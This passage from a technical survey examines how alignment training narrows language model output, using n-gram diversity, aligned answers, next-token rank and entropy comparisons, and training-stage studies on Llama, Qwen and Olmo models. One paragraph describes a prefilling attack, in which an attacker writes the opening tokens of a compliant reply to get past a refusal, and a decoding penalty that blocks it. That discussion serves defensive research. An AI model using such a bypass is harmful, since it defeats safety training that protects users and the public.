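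Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects distinct-n for length by dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected by chance. With this correction, the score for these short answers stays at 0.71. Like pooled distinct-n, EAD mixes repetition within answers with repetition between them. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, which introduced EAD, compared it with people's ratings of how varied the replies from ten dialogue systems were. Rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.42 for distinct-1 to 0.62 for EAD on one set of conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. On Twitter data, EAD still fell as texts got longer. Karouzos and colleagues, who used EAD to follow Olmo 3 through alignment training, average it over n from one to five and cap it at 1. Without a cap, the score could exceed 1 because a long text can contain more distinct 5-grams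 than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

Self-BLEU measures overlap between answers directly. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed it to detect text generators that produce the same few sentences over and over. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares a candidate text with one or more reference texts. BLEU typically takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, for n from one to four, and computes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for candidates that are too short. Self-BLEU treats each answer $g_i$ in a set $G$ of $N$ answers as the candidate and the others as references, then averages the scores:

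$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\left(g_i,\;G\setminus\{g_i\}\right).$$

For the second answer about sleep, the four shares are 6/14, 5/13, 4/12 and 3/11, and their geometric mean is 0.35. The average over all four answers is 0.36. Four answers with no words in common would score zero, even if each one contained the same phrase many times.

Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of answers, because each extra reference gives the candidate's n-grams another chance of a match. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging BLEU over pairs of texts. It also compares human-written sets with equally sized random samples of model outputs. But average pairwise BLEU can't show whether the overlap comes from one long phrase or many short ones.

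The simplest measure that does show this is the share of answers that contain the most common n-gram. In the example, the most common 6-gram is "keep the same bedtime every night", which appears in 100 per cent of the answers. The choice of n matters a great deal because almost any set of long English answers will share "of the", while ten or more words in a row rarely match by accident unless the answers quote something. Shorter n-grams can still be informative when the share is high. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that "once upon a time" appears in 59 per cent of the stories in TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models. In SimpleStories, a newer machine-written collection, the most common 4-gram is "took a deep breath", at 7.5 per cent.

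### A hundred answers to each question

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to base and aligned versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They took 80 short prompts from a set of chatbot test questions, such as how to deal with stress or how CRISPR gene editing works, and sampled 100 answers per prompt from each model.

With the same sampling settings, the aligned models were much less varied overall. At a nucleus-sampling threshold of 0.9, 81 per cent of the 4-grams from the 70B base model were distinct, compared with 44 per cent for the aligned model. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the answers would still overlap more if overall variety were similar, so they lowered the base models' threshold to 0.7. This made the base models more repetitive and brought the percentages of distinct n-grams roughly into line:

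| Model | Threshold | Distinct bigrams | Distinct 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 0.7 | 21.3% | 48.5% |
| 70B aligned | 0.9 | 18.0% | 44.2% |
| 7B base | 0.7 | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| 7B aligned | 0.9 | 17.3% | 45.1% |

The aligned model's answers still shared far more long phrases than the base model's. On average, the most common 10-gram for a prompt appeared in about 60 per cent of the aligned model's answers, almost twice the share for the base model. A quarter of the aligned answers shared a 25-gram, which is about the length of a sentence.

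The two models therefore have similar percentages but repeat themselves in different ways. The aligned model repeats long passages from one answer to the next and varies the text in between. The base model's repetition is more scattered, and some of it is probably within single answers, since base models tend to loop when sampling is restricted. In the 70B pair, the base model remained slightly more varied, but that difference is small compared with the difference in shared 10-grams.

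If 60 per cent is almost twice the base model's figure, the most common 10-gram appeared in more than 30 per cent of the base model's answers, which is surprisingly high. Copying might explain this. Several of the questions are more than ten tokens long, so a model that restates the question will repeat a 10-gram across answers even if it doesn't otherwise reuse phrases. Aligned models restate questions too, so a count that excluded n-grams from the prompt would be a cleaner test.

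### Lining up the answers

Counting n-grams misses phrases that differ by a single word and ignores the order of phrases. Li and colleagues therefore borrowed MAFFT, a program biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. It inserts gaps so that similar stretches line up in the same columns. In the sleep example, "keep the same bedtime every night" starts at the fifth word of the first answer and the ninth word of the third. A gap of the right size before the phrase in the first answer puts it in the same columns in both. MAFFT has a setting for ordinary text that treats each character as one element.

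The researchers lined up the 100 answers to each prompt and dropped every column that fewer than five answers shared. For each remaining column, they computed the proportion of answer pairs with the same character. They then rescaled the results to a common length, averaged them over the 80 prompts and smoothed the curve. The aligned models' answers overlapped more than the base models' at every position, with the largest differences near the beginning and the end. The 7B pair showed the same pattern, although its aligned model had a larger share of distinct 4-grams than its base model. The curves exaggerate how alike the full texts are because they leave out the columns that few answers share.

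The researchers also used the alignment to pick out anchor spans, the long strings that recur word for word in many answers. Their rule has four steps:

1. Find every string of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same position in the alignment in at least 20 per cent of the answers. The same string at two positions counts as two spans.
2. Sort the spans by the number of answers that contain them, then by length.
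3. Take the top span and recount the rest, so that overlapping spans can't claim the same answers twice.
4. Repeat until there are six spans or none left.

"Keep the same bedtime every night" has 33 characters including spaces, so it would qualify if MAFFT lined it up in all four answers.

Li and colleagues drew the spans as flow diagrams. Each block is a span, and the width of the band between two blocks shows how many answers contain the first span and then the second. For a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript, most of the aligned model's 100 answers contain the same long spans in the same order, with different text in between. For the CRISPR question, the aligned model's diagram again has several spans in a fixed order, while the base model's has none.

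A handful of diagrams is qualitative evidence, and the chosen limits of 30 characters, 20 per cent and six spans affect how tidy the diagrams look. Two further checks make the diagrams more convincing. The researchers picked the prompts for the additional examples in the paper's appendix at random. They also measured the proportion of answers inside an anchor span at each position across all 80 prompts, and it was again higher for the aligned models.

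### Do the spans work as an outline?

Li and colleagues suggest that anchor spans serve as an implicit outline, or "blueprint", for long answers. A language model draws its tokens at random and cannot take them back, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If each token had a 0.1 per cent chance of derailing the text, for example, a 500-token answer would derail 39 per cent of the time. A model that returns to fixed passages at regular points can vary the words in between while still following a rough plan. Reinforcement learning would encourage this, because passages that earned a high reward before are a safer choice than new ones.

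Li and colleagues argue that alignment training makes a model's own text more predictable but weakens its ability to predict other text. They found that aligned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predicted documents worse than their base models did, even when the documents were chat transcripts. Extra training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap. When writing its own answers, the aligned model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base model's average was well below 0.7. The researchers argue that some trade-off will remain even with better training methods, because acting towards a goal requires a predictable future.

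Li and colleagues also looked for signs of planning in the activations of the 7B models. They trained linear probes, which predict a property of the text from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, on layer 28 of 32, using 100,000 tokens from each of two text collections. The probes had to predict the tokens one, two and three places beyond the one the model was about to write. They predicted the aligned model's own text more accurately than the base model's own text. When the texts were swapped, the base model's activations predicted the aligned model's text better than the aligned model's activations predicted the base model's text. The researchers take this as a hint that the aligned model writes a subset of what the base model could have written.

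The probe results are weak evidence that the model plans an outline. Halfway through a stock phrase, the next three tokens are easy to predict whether or not the model has planned anything, and Li and colleagues themselves attribute the higher accuracy to the aligned text being more predictable. An outline would have to extend over hundreds of tokens, so a probe that could predict from the first few tokens of an answer which anchor spans would appear much later would be better evidence.

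The repeated spans alone don't show that the model relies on them. The aligned versions of Llama 2 went through SFT before RLHF, and a model that had learned stock phrases from its example answers would also repeat them in a standard order. The subject matter may account for some of the overlap, since there are a limited number of ways to define CRISPR. The base model is an imperfect control for this because it often doesn't answer the question at all. Researchers could test whether the model relies on the anchor spans by blocking them during generation. Less coherent answers would suggest that it does, while equally good answers in other words would suggest that the spans are closer to a habit.

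### Overlap in newer models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found word-for-word repetition in a much larger group of more than 70 models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. Models repeated phrases across their own answers, and models from different companies also produced the same phrases. Asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases "with bold designs", both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

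These examples do not show how often models repeat phrases, and part of the second iPhone phrase comes from the request. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions, and they leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, alignment training or models learning from one another's output. Shared training data, or clichés common to many models, would explain overlap between different companies' models more easily than an outline that each model developed separately. In the fiction that Paech and colleagues analysed, for instance, "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most over-represented trigrams for 69 per cent of the models.

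Jiang and colleagues converted each answer to a sentence embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors were. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this main statistic lacks a suitable baseline. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

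Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how often answers share an idea, much as the most common n-gram measures how often they share wording. They asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. In a set of answers from Jiang and colleagues' study, the figure was 90.2 per cent. These counts are easier to interpret than similarity scores, but neither study collected human answers for comparison, and *Predicting vs. Acting* didn't either. These experiments therefore don't show how often a hundred people answering the same question would share a 10-gram, though it is hard to believe that 60 of them would.

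### Repeated sentence patterns

Two answers can also follow the same grammatical pattern without sharing words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) measure this with syntactic templates. Software labels each word with its part of speech, and a template is a sequence of labels that recurs in a set of texts. For example, the template "determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun" matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a".

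The researchers had nine aligned models summarise film reviews, news articles and medical studies, and compared their summaries with human ones. They extracted the 100 most common templates from each set of texts. The table gives results for templates six labels long, with the range across the nine models.

| Task | Human texts with a template | Model texts with a template | Templates per word, human | Templates per word, models |
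|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 89–100% | 0.040 | 0.041–0.151 |
| News | 36% | 83–97% | 0.013 | 0.024–0.042 |
| Medical studies | 83% | 67–100% | 0.049 | 0.011–0.052 |

Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so the rate per word is a fairer comparison than the percentages, which make the models look much more formulaic than people. For news, every model's rate per word was nearly twice the human rate or more. For film reviews, three of the models were close to the human rate, including GPT-4o at 0.041. For medical studies, which people also write to a formula, only two of the nine models exceeded the human rate. On all three tasks, a compression program could shrink the sequence of labels further for every model than for the human summaries, which indicates more repetition. The share of OLMo's film summaries that contained a template stayed between 96 and 98 per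 cent when the temperature or nucleus threshold was changed.

To find out where the templates came from, Shaib and colleagues labelled a random 10 billion tokens of OLMo's published pretraining data and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six labels. The list contained 75 per cent of the templates in OLMo's output, but 34 per cent of random sequences that were not templates. (The paper's abstract instead gives 76 per cent for the templates and 35 per cent for human-written text.) The researchers also tested versions of the model saved during pretraining. The first, saved after 4 billion tokens, already predicted text that matched the templates better than other text. They conclude that the model learns most templates in pretraining and that alignment training does not overwrite them.

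That conclusion is plausible, but alignment training could still have a large effect. Templates are by definition frequent in the model's output, and sequences that are frequent in one body of English tend to be frequent in another, so templates were likely to appear in the pretraining data more often than random sequences. More importantly, a pattern can exist in the pretraining data and still become much more common after alignment training, as "underscore" did in Llama's scientific abstracts. Shaib and colleagues did not compare OLMo's output with that of its base model, so their data cannot show whether this happened to the templates.

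*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) compares eight pairs of base and aligned models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. It measures grammatical overlap between a reply and the human message before it, not between separate answers. Each model wrote replies at the same 1,901 points in everyday English conversations, and a parser listed the grammar rules in each reply, such as a sentence consisting of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. In all eight pairs, the aligned model reused more of the rules from the preceding message than the base model did, with odds of reuse 1.56 times as high.

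However, the aligned models' replies also shared more rules with messages from unrelated conversations. A reply that contains a wider variety of rules will match more of the rules in any message. When Eberstadt held the number of different rules in a reply constant, the result reversed, and the odds of reuse were 0.60 times as high for the aligned models. The same effect could occur with templates in separate answers, so a matched-pair study of them would need to control for the number of different rules in each answer as well as its length.

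## Changes in next-token probabilities

A model repeats a phrase across answers when it gives each successive token of that phrase a high probability. Phrase counts are therefore indirect evidence about next-token distributions. Researchers can also compare the distributions directly by running the base and aligned models on the same text and recording each model's next-token probabilities at every position. This shows where in an answer the two models differ and by how much.

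### From probabilities to phrase counts

The probability that a model writes a phrase at a given point is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $x$ is the text so far and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the phrase,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Small changes in the probability of each token compound over a phrase. A model completes a ten-token phrase 35 per cent of the time if each token has a probability of 0.90, and 60 per cent of the time if each has a probability of 0.95. The share of Llama 2 answers that contained the most common 10-gram differed by about as much between the base and aligned models.

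A phrase can also become more common through a change in its first token alone. Suppose a base model opens 1 per cent of its answers with "Thank" and nearly always continues with "you for asking". If training raises the probability of "Thank" to 50 per cent, the phrase becomes fifty times as frequent, even though the distributions after "Thank" are unchanged. Comparing next-token probabilities at each position can distinguish this from a change in the later tokens, which a phrase count cannot do.

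### Measuring the difference at one position

When the base and aligned models are given the same text, they have the same preceding tokens at every position, so earlier word choices cannot cause the difference in their next-token probabilities. The comparison still depends on who wrote the text. If the aligned model wrote it, the base model is predicting tokens partway through an assistant's reply that it might never have begun.

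Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some position:

| Token | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| its | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P$ for the aligned model's distribution and $Q$ for the base model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

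where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the example it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2), or 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.52, so studies need to state the direction. Some use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Here it is 0.10.

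### The rank test

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a simpler test, which later studies have adopted:

1. The aligned model answers a query by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the query and the aligned model's answer up to that point.
3. The researchers sort the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and look up the rank of the token that the aligned model chose.

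*Think Outside the Policy* (2025) writes this base rank as

$$\operatorname{rank}(y_t)=1+\left|\{v:\ell(v)>\ell(y_t)\}\right|,$$

where $\ell(v)$ is the base model's score for token $v$. The rank is one plus the number of tokens that the base model scores higher. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, Lin and colleagues found these averages over 1,000 queries:

| Type of position | Base rank of the chosen token | Share of positions |
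|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | above 3 | 7.8% |

The shifted share measured across three pairs of models was slightly lower, at 5 to 7 per cent. In two of these pairs, the aligned model had gone through SFT but not RLHF.

Most tokens at shifted positions were what Lin and colleagues call stylistic. Some open a reply politely ("Thank", "Hello", "glad"), and others begin a list ("Here", "including", "1"). "However", "sorry", "cannot" and "apolog" introduce warnings and refusals, and "Rem", the start of "Remember", introduces a closing reminder. Words that carried facts were mostly at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

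The differences were largest at the start of answers. After about five tokens, the chosen token's average rank in the base model's predictions was below 5, and towards the end the base model's probability for that token approached 1. Lin and colleagues took this as direct evidence for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", according to which alignment training mainly teaches a model the format and style of an assistant, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. They also prompted base models with instructions and just three example answers in an assistant's style. Strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-Chat on the study's test queries.

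The percentages make the two models look more similar than they are. The models preferred different tokens at 22.3 per cent of positions, or about once every four or five tokens, so the base model would soon have produced different text if it had been writing the response itself. Words such as "sorry" and "cannot" also affect more than style, because they can determine whether the user gets an answer at all.

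The test also misses probability changes that leave the top token the same. In the three-token example, "the" ranks first in both models, so the position counts as unshifted, even though the probability of "the" rises from 0.50 in the base model to 0.90 in the aligned model.

### The branching factor

Entropy measures this kind of narrowing. At one position it is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v).$$

If $k$ tokens are equally likely, $H=\ln k$, so $e^H=k$. For unequal probabilities, $e^H$ is the effective number of choices. In the example, the base model's entropy is 1.03, or 2.8 effective choices, and the aligned model's is 0.39, or 1.5.

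Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, extend this to whole answers. If the entropy of all $N$ tokens together is $H_{\text{total}}$, there are effectively $e^{H_{\text{total}}}$ different answers. A tree that splits into $B$ branches at each of $N$ steps has $B^N$ ends. Setting the two numbers equal gives the branching factor:

$$B=e^{H_{\text{total}}/N}.$$

If every position were like the one in the example, the base model would effectively have about 30,000 ways to write ten tokens, and the aligned model would have about 50.

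Yang and colleagues estimated branching factors for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short answers, they computed the entropy at every step. For long answers, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes much less computation and, as the text gets longer, approaches the same value. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions, writing news and stories, and continuing random strings.

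The base models' branching factors were roughly 2 to 5 times those of the aligned models. The gap could be much larger at the start of an answer, where a base model had about 12 effective choices for the next token and its aligned version had 1.2. Alignment training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

The ratios depend on the sampling settings. The main experiments applied a nucleus threshold of 0.9 before computing the entropy. In the three-token example, that would leave the aligned model only "the", for a branching factor of 1, while the base model would keep all three tokens. The ratio would rise from 1.9 to 2.8. Lower temperatures can reduce the ratio. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factors of Llama 3 70B were almost the same, at 1.31 for the base model and 1.28 for the aligned one.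 Yang and colleagues also warn against comparing raw values between model families, because a tokenizer with longer tokens changes the number of steps.

Because alignment training leaves few plausible tokens, changing the sampling settings has less effect. On the same kind of questions, turning off the nucleus threshold and raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered the 70B base model's accuracy from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, but the aligned model's only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent.

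A branching factor measures variation in wording rather than meaning. A model that chooses evenly between two synonyms has a branching factor of 2 at that position, even if the rest of the answer is always the same. The branching factor also does not reliably predict n-gram diversity. Yang and colleagues found that it correlated positively with distinct-n for some models and tasks and negatively for others.

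### Why the models converge later in an answer

The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and aligned models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, which gives the model no assistant style to continue. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the models' own text with random ones and let the models continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the models added text. The decline therefore seems to come mostly from a model having its own output in its context. Alignment training lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper.

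The finding that alignment training mostly affects early tokens is hard to interpret. Late in an answer, the preceding text often makes the models before and after training nearly certain of the same next token, so the KL divergence between them is small. A small divergence there could therefore mean that training barely changed the model's late predictions, or only that the next token was easy to predict. Answers also differ in length, which *Think Outside the Policy* identifies as a problem for reasoning tasks. The 200th token may be the end of one answer and the middle of another, so an average by absolute position mixes the two.

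### Giving a base model the aligned model's words

Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model can already produce predictable continuations with little variety, and that alignment training steers it toward them with tokens such as "Sure". They tested this by having the base Llama 3 70B write most of an answer. Whenever the probability of its top token was low, the much smaller aligned Llama 3 8B supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the answer, so in effect the base model was given a short opening in the aligned style.

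The base model's branching factor then fell quickly on the instructions Lin and colleagues had compiled, and more slowly on multiple-choice questions. This supports the idea that a few words are enough to make a base model much more predictable, but it is weaker evidence that the style of those words matters. The smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was uncertain, and a few well-chosen words from any competent writer might also have settled the direction of the answer. Repeating the test with words from a small base model would show how much the aligned style adds.

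### Base-favoured tokens

Rank and entropy describe the tokens that a model is likely to choose. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines the tokens that lost probability during alignment. It calls a token base-favoured at a given position if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does. In the three-token example, "a" and "its" are base-favoured.

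One study examined where in an answer the base model's preferences survive safety training. It compared harmless instructions with harmful requests whose replies already began with words meant to bypass a refusal. At the first three positions, there were about 45 tokens favoured by the base model for the harmful requests and 30 for the harmless ones. From the sixteenth position on, the counts were about 35 and 25. These counts presumably included only likely tokens, since the full vocabulary has more than 100,000. The most frequent base-favoured tokens were line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and the marker that ends a turn, not harmful words.

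The count is a poor measure of the preferences that training failed to remove, although Bach and colleagues interpret the late tokens as such preferences. Probabilities add up to one, so whenever the two models' distributions differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the aligned model does. If training had changed nothing, every old preference would survive and the count would be zero. The KL divergence is better evidence for their view. On harmful requests it fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within twenty tokens, so the aligned model's later predictions were closer to the base model's. The position-by-position counts also compare a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 aligned model, so they include differences between the two releases.

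In one experiment, as the aligned Llama 3.1 8B generated text, researchers lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to the base model's preference for it. They tested this penalty against an attack in which the attacker writes the first four tokens of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. The penalty reduced the attack's success rate from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, and scores on most general benchmarks changed by no more than one or two points. Moving later predictions further from the base model's can therefore prevent harmful continuations. The experiment does not show that the line breaks and brackets were responsible, because the penalty applied to all base-favoured tokens.

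### Finding the text that each model predicts better

All these tests average over positions or sort them by a rule chosen in advance. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, search for the relevant kinds of text automatically. They use about 80 million words of existing web pages, books, code and other documents, so neither model has written the text it predicts. The method has four steps:

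1. For each word, a separate language model computes a vector of 768 numbers that represents the word in its context. The researchers append the probabilities that the two models under comparison gave the word.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This dictionary has 3,000 features. The two probabilities get extra weight, so that the features reflect them as well as the context.
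3. For each feature, they collect the words that activate it most strongly and keep the feature only if one model predicts those words clearly better. The median difference in probability has to exceed 0.1, or one probability has to be typically more than 2.7 times the other.
4. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes what the words have in common, and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

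On average, alignment training made the models worse at predicting this text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so lower values mean better predictions. Per-word perplexity rose from 9.9 for the base version of Llama 2 7B to 13.9 for the chat version, and from 9.8 to 12.8 for OLMo 2 7B after DPO. However, the chat version of Llama 2 made better predictions on 17 of the 26 features that separated it from its base model. It was better at predicting exclamation marks after emotional statements, commas before a form of address in dialogue, and "were" after "if you". The base model better predicted source credits and the layout of archives, such as the double commas in parish records. OLMo's DPO version predicted set phrases such as "have a word with" better than its base model did.

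The count of 17 features is consistent with the higher perplexity, because a feature can cover very little text and small losses elsewhere never pass the threshold. The result suggests that alignment training improved the prediction of some conversational wording even in books and web pages, but it doesn't establish that a model also writes such wording more often. Tjuatja and Neubig checked this for eight strings and confirmed six, but they compared the base models of two different families, not a base model with its aligned version.

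### Predicting what people do

The same approach can test how well a model predicts human behaviour. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected Psych-201, a set of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, the items and everything the participant did. In one experiment, participants press one key if a string is an English word, such as "seaplane", and another if it is not, such as "bunkpunk".

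The researchers gave the models the transcripts and recorded the negative log-probability that each model assigned to each human response. Lower scores mean better predictions. For example, when a participant pressed E, the score is 0.22 if the model had given E a probability of 0.8, and 0.69 if the probability was 0.5. They tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on held-out participants.

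Base models predicted people better than their aligned versions in almost every comparison, but the gap was small. Measured as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, it averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models adapted to images. By the usual convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. The gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

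Lower entropy could explain some of this, since people's choices are noisy and an overconfident model scores badly when someone makes a choice it gave a low probability. But aligned models were also less accurate on a set of experiments with discrete choices. Lower entropy alone would not change how often the model's top choice matches the human one, so training must have changed some of the top choices as well. The chat template is not the cause either, because the main results don't use it and adding it made the predictions worse.

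*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The base model still did better about five times as often as the aligned model when both received the same plain prompt or both received the chat template. The result reversed on one-shot games, where the aligned model did better in 57 comparisons and the base model in 14, and on choices between lotteries, where the split was 62 to 28. In bargaining, aligned models did better in the first round and much worse from the second round on.

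Shapira and colleagues attribute this to training on answers that human raters approve of. Such training would help where people act much as textbook theory recommends, and hurt where they retaliate, bluff or return favours after several rounds. The reversal suggests that a general loss of ability is unlikely to be the cause. It also means that aligned models are less human-like on average, but not for every kind of decision.

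### Whether the changes are superficial

The rank test shows that strong disagreements are rare on text that the aligned model wrote. To find out whether they matter, researchers have to change the tokens at those positions and see what happens. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026) did this for RLVR in *Sparse but Critical*, using Qwen2.5-32B and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They studied SimpleRL, a version whose training limited how far it could move from the base model, and another version trained with DAPO, a less restrictive method. On the trained models' own answers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. SFT of the same base model changed far more positions.

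The researchers then let the base model write the answers, but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the two distributions diverged strongly. They also did the reverse. These are the results on the 2024 problems:

| Model writing most of the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
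| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Replacing a few per cent of the tokens produced the whole gain in accuracy, although many of the swapped words would look interchangeable to a reader. The average change per token is a poor measure of the effect on an answer, because each token affects all the tokens after it.

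The changes are still shallow in one sense, because training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At the strongly divergent positions, the trained model's top token was already among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and 90 per cent for SimpleRL. But the base model could not have identified the right swaps alone, since the experiment used the trained model at every step.

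Other studies of mathematical training also find the change concentrated in a few places. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the half of the tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 99.8 per cent of the total change in log-probability, and the top tenth for 70.3 per cent. Some of this is unavoidable, since a token that already has a probability of 0.999 can hardly rise. DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions, so the pattern is not universal. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT shifted many tokens unrelated to the task. In a proof, "But" can be more than a stylistic choice, because it can mark the point where the model starts to correct a mistake.

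These results concern mathematics, whereas most of the tokens that Lin and colleagues found were greetings, list markers and warnings in ordinary chat. For chat models, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of the change and add only that part to a base model. This reproduced the aligned model's safety behaviour but did not fully match its performance on mathematical word problems or on questions that test for common misconceptions. "Superficial" therefore fairly describes much of alignment training's effect on the tone and layout of chat replies. It is misleading for the training as a whole, which can change whether a model refuses a request, solves a problem or predicts a person's next move while leaving most top-ranked tokens unchanged.

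## Which training stage narrows the output, and whether meaning narrows too

Comparing a base model with its final aligned version shows how much the output narrowed, but not which stage of training narrowed it. An early attempt to identify that stage, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), was mistaken. Its pseudonymous author, janus, tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, the model kept answering, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer. Many of the tokens had a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers, while the older base model davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 produced nonsense. When janus altered part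 of an answer and let the model continue, the text often returned to the same conclusion, once with an identical final sentence.

janus blamed RLHF and named it in the post's original title. Several sources later told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. By then janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the premise.

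In the follow-up post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a researcher at the company Conjecture tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two models. Four prompts provide only weak evidence, and the first version of the comparison wrongly used davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that both instruction-following models came from code-davinci-002.

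One commenter disagreed with the conclusion because they had found that text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002. The commenter argued that entropy per token could miss this. Even if every story ends in a wedding party, the model may still have many ways to word each sentence. The open questions are which training stage reduces variety and whether it does so in wording, meaning or both.

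### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

To tell which stage caused a change, researchers need the model from before and after that stage, and they need to know what data the stage used. According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier studies attributed the narrowing of stories to DPO, of creative writing more generally to the reward stage, and of mathematical reasoning to SFT. These studies used different models and data, so their disagreement could come from the training methods or from the training examples.

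Olmo 3's published checkpoints, the copies of the model saved after each stage, make a better comparison possible. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters:

- the base model;
- three "Think" models, saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR;
- three "Instruct" models, saved after the same three stages with different data;
- six "RL-Zero" models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

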